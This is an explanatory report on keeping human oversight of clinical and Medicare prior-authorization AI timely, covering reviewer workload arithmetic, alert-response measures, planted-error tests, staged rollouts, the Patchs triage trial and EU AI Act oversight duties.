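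Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late, rushed start and technical faults that it said had not affected clinical review. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), EFF's account of the records, goes further and describes widespread denials and reports of patient harm. The letters Hanson examined cover only the first three months and don't establish that anyone lost care they needed, though a three-week wait for an injection is itself a harm to a patient in pain.

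WISeR's future is uncertain. The GAO legal decision *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* found that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the programme to Congress. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December.

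### How many minutes each file gets

Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to decide standard requests for medical services within seven days, half the previous limit. They have to decide urgent requests within 72 hours. A shorter deadline helps patients only if the insurer has enough reviewers, so the workload condition applies here too.

Suppose 200 requests a day need a person's decision, and five reviewers each spend six hours a day reading them. Together they have 1,800 minutes a day, or nine minutes per request. Now suppose a software fault has left a backlog of 600 requests.

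| Situation | Files | Reviewer minutes | Minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backlog, one day | 200 | 1,800 | 9 |
| Clear the backlog in seven days | 2,000 | 12,600 | 6.3 |
| Clear the backlog in three days | 1,200 | 5,400 | 4.5 |

If *R* is the reviewers' total minutes per day, *N* the number of new files per day, *B* the backlog and *D* the number of days allowed, reviewers can spend *RD* / (*ND* + *B*) minutes on each file. A shorter deadline leaves less time for every file, including new ones, unless there is no backlog, in which case *D* cancels out and the deadline has no effect. The table is also based on reviewers working every day. If they have weekends off, they have only one working day to review a request that arrives on Friday evening with a 72-hour limit.

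If reading the history, the doctor's recommendation and the notes takes ten minutes, this insurer can't meet the Medicare rule even on a good day. It could hire a sixth reviewer, which would give each file 10.8 minutes. It could also let software approve clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. If 62% of requests passed at that stage, as in Texas, 76 files a day would remain and each could have almost 24 minutes. Software that approves too readily costs the insurer money, but it doesn't deprive a patient of care. The extra time per file disappears if the insurer then cuts reviewers to match, so a regulator should ask for the minutes spent on each denial as well as the date of the decision.

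## Testing whether the checks work in time

A hospital or insurer can have enough reviewers, clear deadlines and a written escalation path and still act too late for some patients, so it has to measure whether it acts in time. A sensible order is to run the software silently, rehearse the escalation path, plant known errors, start on a few wards with a comparison group, and then keep monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, recommends a similar sequence, with stronger evidence required as the AI gets closer to an irreversible step.

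### Six measures

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first look | Minutes from the alert until a person opens the case | Nobody may act afterwards |
| Time to effective action | Minutes from the alert until the first step that can change the outcome, such as a dose of antibiotics | Staff may choose the step after seeing the results |
| Share acted on within the time window | Patients who got that step in time, divided by all who needed it | The count may omit patients whom the AI missed |
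| Unanswered alerts | Alerts that nobody accepted before the last timeout | Somebody may accept an alert and never go |
| Minutes per review | Time a person spends examining one case | A case may stay open on a screen while the reviewer does something else |
| Share of outputs changed | Outputs the reviewer altered or stopped, divided by all reviewed | A low figure has two opposite explanations |

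In both versions of the surgical ward case, the nurse opened the alert after 25 minutes, but the antibiotics started in time only in the version with the timeout. A hospital that reports only how quickly staff open alerts would rate both the same.

The share of patients with the problem who are treated within the time window is the measure closest to the check's purpose. If the software flags 80% of patients with the problem and staff treat 75% of those patients in time, only 60% of all patients with the problem get timely treatment through an alert.

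False alarms need no treatment, so they count towards workload but not treatment times. A clinician has to decide afterwards which alerts were false, preferably without knowing how quickly staff responded.

### A log of 20 alerts

This invented log covers one month on one ward and is sorted by time of day. All 20 patients needed treatment within two hours of the alert. Times in the middle columns are in minutes after the alert.

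| Alert | First look | Effective action | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | 6 | 41 | Yes |
| 08:55 | 12 | 58 | Yes |
| 09:40 | 4 | 35 | Yes |
| 10:15 | 9 | 52 | Yes |
| 11:05 | 15 | 70 | Yes |
| 11:50 | 7 | 44 | Yes |
| 12:30 | 22 | 88 | Yes |
| 13:20 | 10 | 49 | Yes |
| 14:05 | 5 | 38 | Yes |
| 15:10 | 14 | 66 | Yes |
| 16:00 | 8 | 47 | Yes |
| 17:25 | 18 | 79 | Yes |
| 18:15 | 11 | 55 | Yes |
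| 19:30 | 25 | 96 | Yes |
| 21:10 | 30 | 112 | Yes |
| 22:45 | 38 | 141 | No |
| 00:20 | 45 | 165 | No |
| 02:05 | 52 | 178 | No |
| 03:40 | None | None | No |
| 05:15 | 41 | 150 | No |

Staff treated all 14 daytime patients in time, but only one of the six at night. A manager could still present any of the overall figures as evidence that the ward is safe. The median time to effective action is 68 minutes, little more than half the window, even if the unanswered alert counts as the longest. The average for the other 19 alerts is 82 minutes, and staff opened all 19 within an hour.

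The median depends on the middle of the list, and here the middle cases are all from the daytime. The night cases could have taken three days instead of three hours without changing the median. Even with only 20 alerts, chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern. If five late cases fell at random among the alerts, all five would be at night about once in 2,600 times.

The log also helps to find the cause of late responses. Among answered alerts, the median time to first look was about 30 minutes longer at night than in the daytime, and the steps after it took about 65 minutes longer. If night staff had opened every alert within ten minutes but then worked at their usual pace, two of the five answered night cases would still have been late. If they had opened alerts no faster but then acted at the typical daytime pace, all five would have been in time, so this ward needs a doctor who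 can come at night more than it needs louder alerts.

### Silent running and rehearsal

A silent run, like Mass General Brigham's test of its sepsis model, can show how many alerts there would be, how many would be true, and how long before the staff's own response they would come. It can't show what staff would do with an alert.

A silent run often has to last longer than a project plan allows. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 60 patients with the problem. A ward that sees two such patients a week would need seven months, so several wards usually have to pool their data. Hospitals also need to choose useful measures. Lana Tikhomirov, who worked on a review of silent trials, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that some trials focused on measures of no clinical use and others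 gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

The rehearsal tests both the staff and their phones. Someone sends an alert about a fictional patient at 03:00 on a Sunday and times each step until the right person reaches the right bed. In some rehearsals, the first phone should be off to test the timeout. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and governance problems, recommends simulating the workflow before launch and preparing a plan for withdrawing the system.

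A rehearsal can reveal a wrong number on the staff list or a deputy who doesn't know she is the deputy. A run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if one alert in four failed to arrive, ten rehearsals in a row would still succeed about 6% of the time. Staff may also respond faster when they recognise a test. Organisers have to call off a rehearsal if the ward is busy, so rehearsals tend to miss the busiest nights.

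### Planting errors to test the reviewer

If reviewers change 2% of an AI's outputs, the AI may make few mistakes, or the reviewers may miss most of them. Leaving aside needless changes, the 2% is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch, so it isn't enough to determine either one.

A hospital can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting outputs it knows to be wrong in their normal work. The table shows two hypothetical services that each change 20 of every 1,000 outputs.

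| | Attentive reviewers | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Real errors corrected, per 1,000 outputs | 20 | 20 |
| Real errors missed, per 1,000 outputs | 2 | 80 |

The last row follows from the other two. If reviewers caught a fifth of the planted errors, the 20 real errors they corrected are probably about a fifth of the total, which would be around 100.

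This works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A draft that addresses a man as "Mrs" is easier to catch than one that relies on last year's drug list, so it is best to copy errors the system has made before. Planted errors also have to be much rarer than in the message-drafting simulation, because people search harder when they expect to find something. At two planted errors per 100 drafts, a group of clinics with 300 drafted replies a day would need a little over eight days to plant 50.

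A planted error must never reach a patient. With drafted replies, the software can hold back every planted error after the doctor approves it. With deterioration alerts, a false alert on a working ward would take a nurse away from real patients, so the hospital should replay old cases in time set aside for the test. The result will be a best case, because the nurses will know they are being tested and will have no other calls to answer.

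Airport security uses the same principle when software adds pictures of weapons to some X-rays of bags. Staff should know in advance that some errors are planted, and results should go to the ward as a whole, for the same reasons as with review times. A high catch rate shows that reviewers can recognise errors, but not that they do so soon enough or that patients benefit.

### Starting in stages with a comparison group

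When a hospital switches on a system everywhere at once, it can compare its results only with earlier results, as RWJBarnabas had to. A better approach is a *stepped-wedge* design, in which wards start one after another, as Kaiser Permanente's hospitals did, but in a fully random order.

Suppose the share of patients treated in time rises from 60% to 75% on wards with the alerts. If it also rises from 60% to 70% on wards that don't have the alerts yet, perhaps because the hospital has hired more doctors, the alerts account for only about five of the 15 percentage points.

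In a staged start, the software should run silently on the wards still waiting to use it, as happened with half the emergency calls in the Copenhagen trial. Both groups then include patients who reached the same score, and time to treatment can be measured from the same point for each. This design can show whether more patients get treatment in time, but a few wards over a few months will rarely have enough deaths to show whether the software saves lives.

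### The Patchs trial in English general practice

*Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024) describes a trial that measures whether patients get a timely answer, rather than how accurate the software is. The trial tests an optional AI feature of Patchs, an online request system that about 1,000 English practices used when the trial was planned. The feature reads each request, labels it emergency, urgent or routine, and moves emergency and urgent requests to the top of the list. It also tells some patients to contact emergency services or the NHS 111 telephone service instead.

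The researchers planned to randomly assign at least 20 practices to get the AI and at least 20 to continue without it for 12 months. The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that staff complete late, meaning after more than 48 hours for urgent requests or 24 hours for emergencies. In earlier data from 80 practices, 6.5% of requests were urgent or emergencies, and staff completed a quarter of those late. Patients and clinicians told the researchers that a fall of five percentage points would be worthwhile. For a practice with 50 urgent or emergency requests a month, that means two or three fewer late each month.

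The practices without AI don't hear about the trial until it ends, because disappointed practices might stop using Patchs. The software still labels their requests without showing anyone the labels, so the researchers can see where the AI and unaided staff disagree.

This comparison is valuable because, in the AI group, the trial counts the AI's label as correct whenever staff leave it unchanged. If a receptionist never checked the labels, the AI's measured accuracy would be 100%.

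The same rule affects the main outcome. In the AI group, a request counts as urgent if the AI labelled it urgent and nobody objected, whereas in the other group staff have to apply the label themselves. Suppose a practice has 100 urgent requests and completes 25 late. If the AI also labels 40 milder requests urgent and staff complete two of those late, the late share falls from 25% to 19%, even though nobody gets help sooner. Brown and colleagues plan a second analysis that uses the AI's labels to define urgency in both groups, which should reveal such an effect.

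A 24-hour limit is also generous for an emergency. If staff deal with a possible heart attack after 20 hours, the case counts as on time. The trial also records the time to the first staff action, which may be the more useful result for the most dangerous requests.

Practices that decline the AI after being assigned to it count as comparison practices in the main analysis. This partly undoes the randomisation, because practices that accept may be better organised. The trial may also be too small. In the researchers' simulations, its chance of detecting a real improvement was nearly 100% if all practices were alike but 21% if they differed widely, so a result of "no clear difference" might be only weak evidence that the AI doesn't help.

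Brown, the chief investigator, owns shares in Spectra Analytics, the company that makes Patchs, and works part-time as the company's chief medical officer. To limit his influence, the researchers published their plan and will not learn which group had the AI until they finish the analysis. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024) gives 30 April 2026 as the completion date and lists no results.

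### Monitoring after the launch

A system can get worse even if nobody changes it, because patients, staff and equipment change. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, recommends tracking both the AI's accuracy and how often people override it. The hospital should also keep reporting the share of patients treated in time, separately for days and nights, and repeat the planted-error test after every major software update.

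Monthly figures vary a lot by chance. If a ward has 20 true alerts a month and treats 75% of patients in time over the long run, a month at 60% or 90% is not unusual. Staff should read the record of every late case instead of waiting for a trend. Monitoring can show that something has changed, but it rarely shows why without a comparison group.

Some evidence suggests that this stage gets little attention. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live.

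The review's finding doesn't support that conclusion, because a paper about a model's accuracy may leave out the committee that meets every month to discuss the model. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* describes a health system that monitored its AI through its existing management arrangements, without a separate procedure. A reviewer looking for a formal mechanism could have recorded that there was none. Yesil doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so it is hard to check what the review counted as formal.

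Twelve studies are also a small sample. Even if one deployment in five reported formal oversight, 12 studies chosen at random would include none about 7% of the time. The sample is unusual too, because few products get studied at all. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 US-cleared devices to registered prospective trials. The 12 studies do suggest that researchers rarely consider continuing oversight worth reporting, which leaves other hospitals with few examples to copy.

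### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union will legally require monitoring and human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers how makers design these systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people who oversee a system should be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, reject or override an output, and interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

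Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would help an investigator reconstruct a late response.

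The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were behind schedule. The new dates come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
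| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many deterioration scores and image-sorting tools are medical devices, so the later date will often apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the duties cover systems already on the market only if somebody substantially modifies them after the relevant date, and that separate provisions exist for public authorities. A private hospital that buys a deterioration score in early 2028 could use it for years without these duties applying, unless it writes them into the contract.

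The rules for medical devices may change again. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices in Europe, notes that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate proposal that would exempt devices from the high-risk requirements unless the European Commission specifically applied them.

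Neither article sets a time limit for a review, so a hospital could comply with both and still reach patients too late. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that by focusing on makers, the Act does too little about the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. A maker can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but only the hospital knows whether one doctor is covering six wards at 03:00, and Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff.
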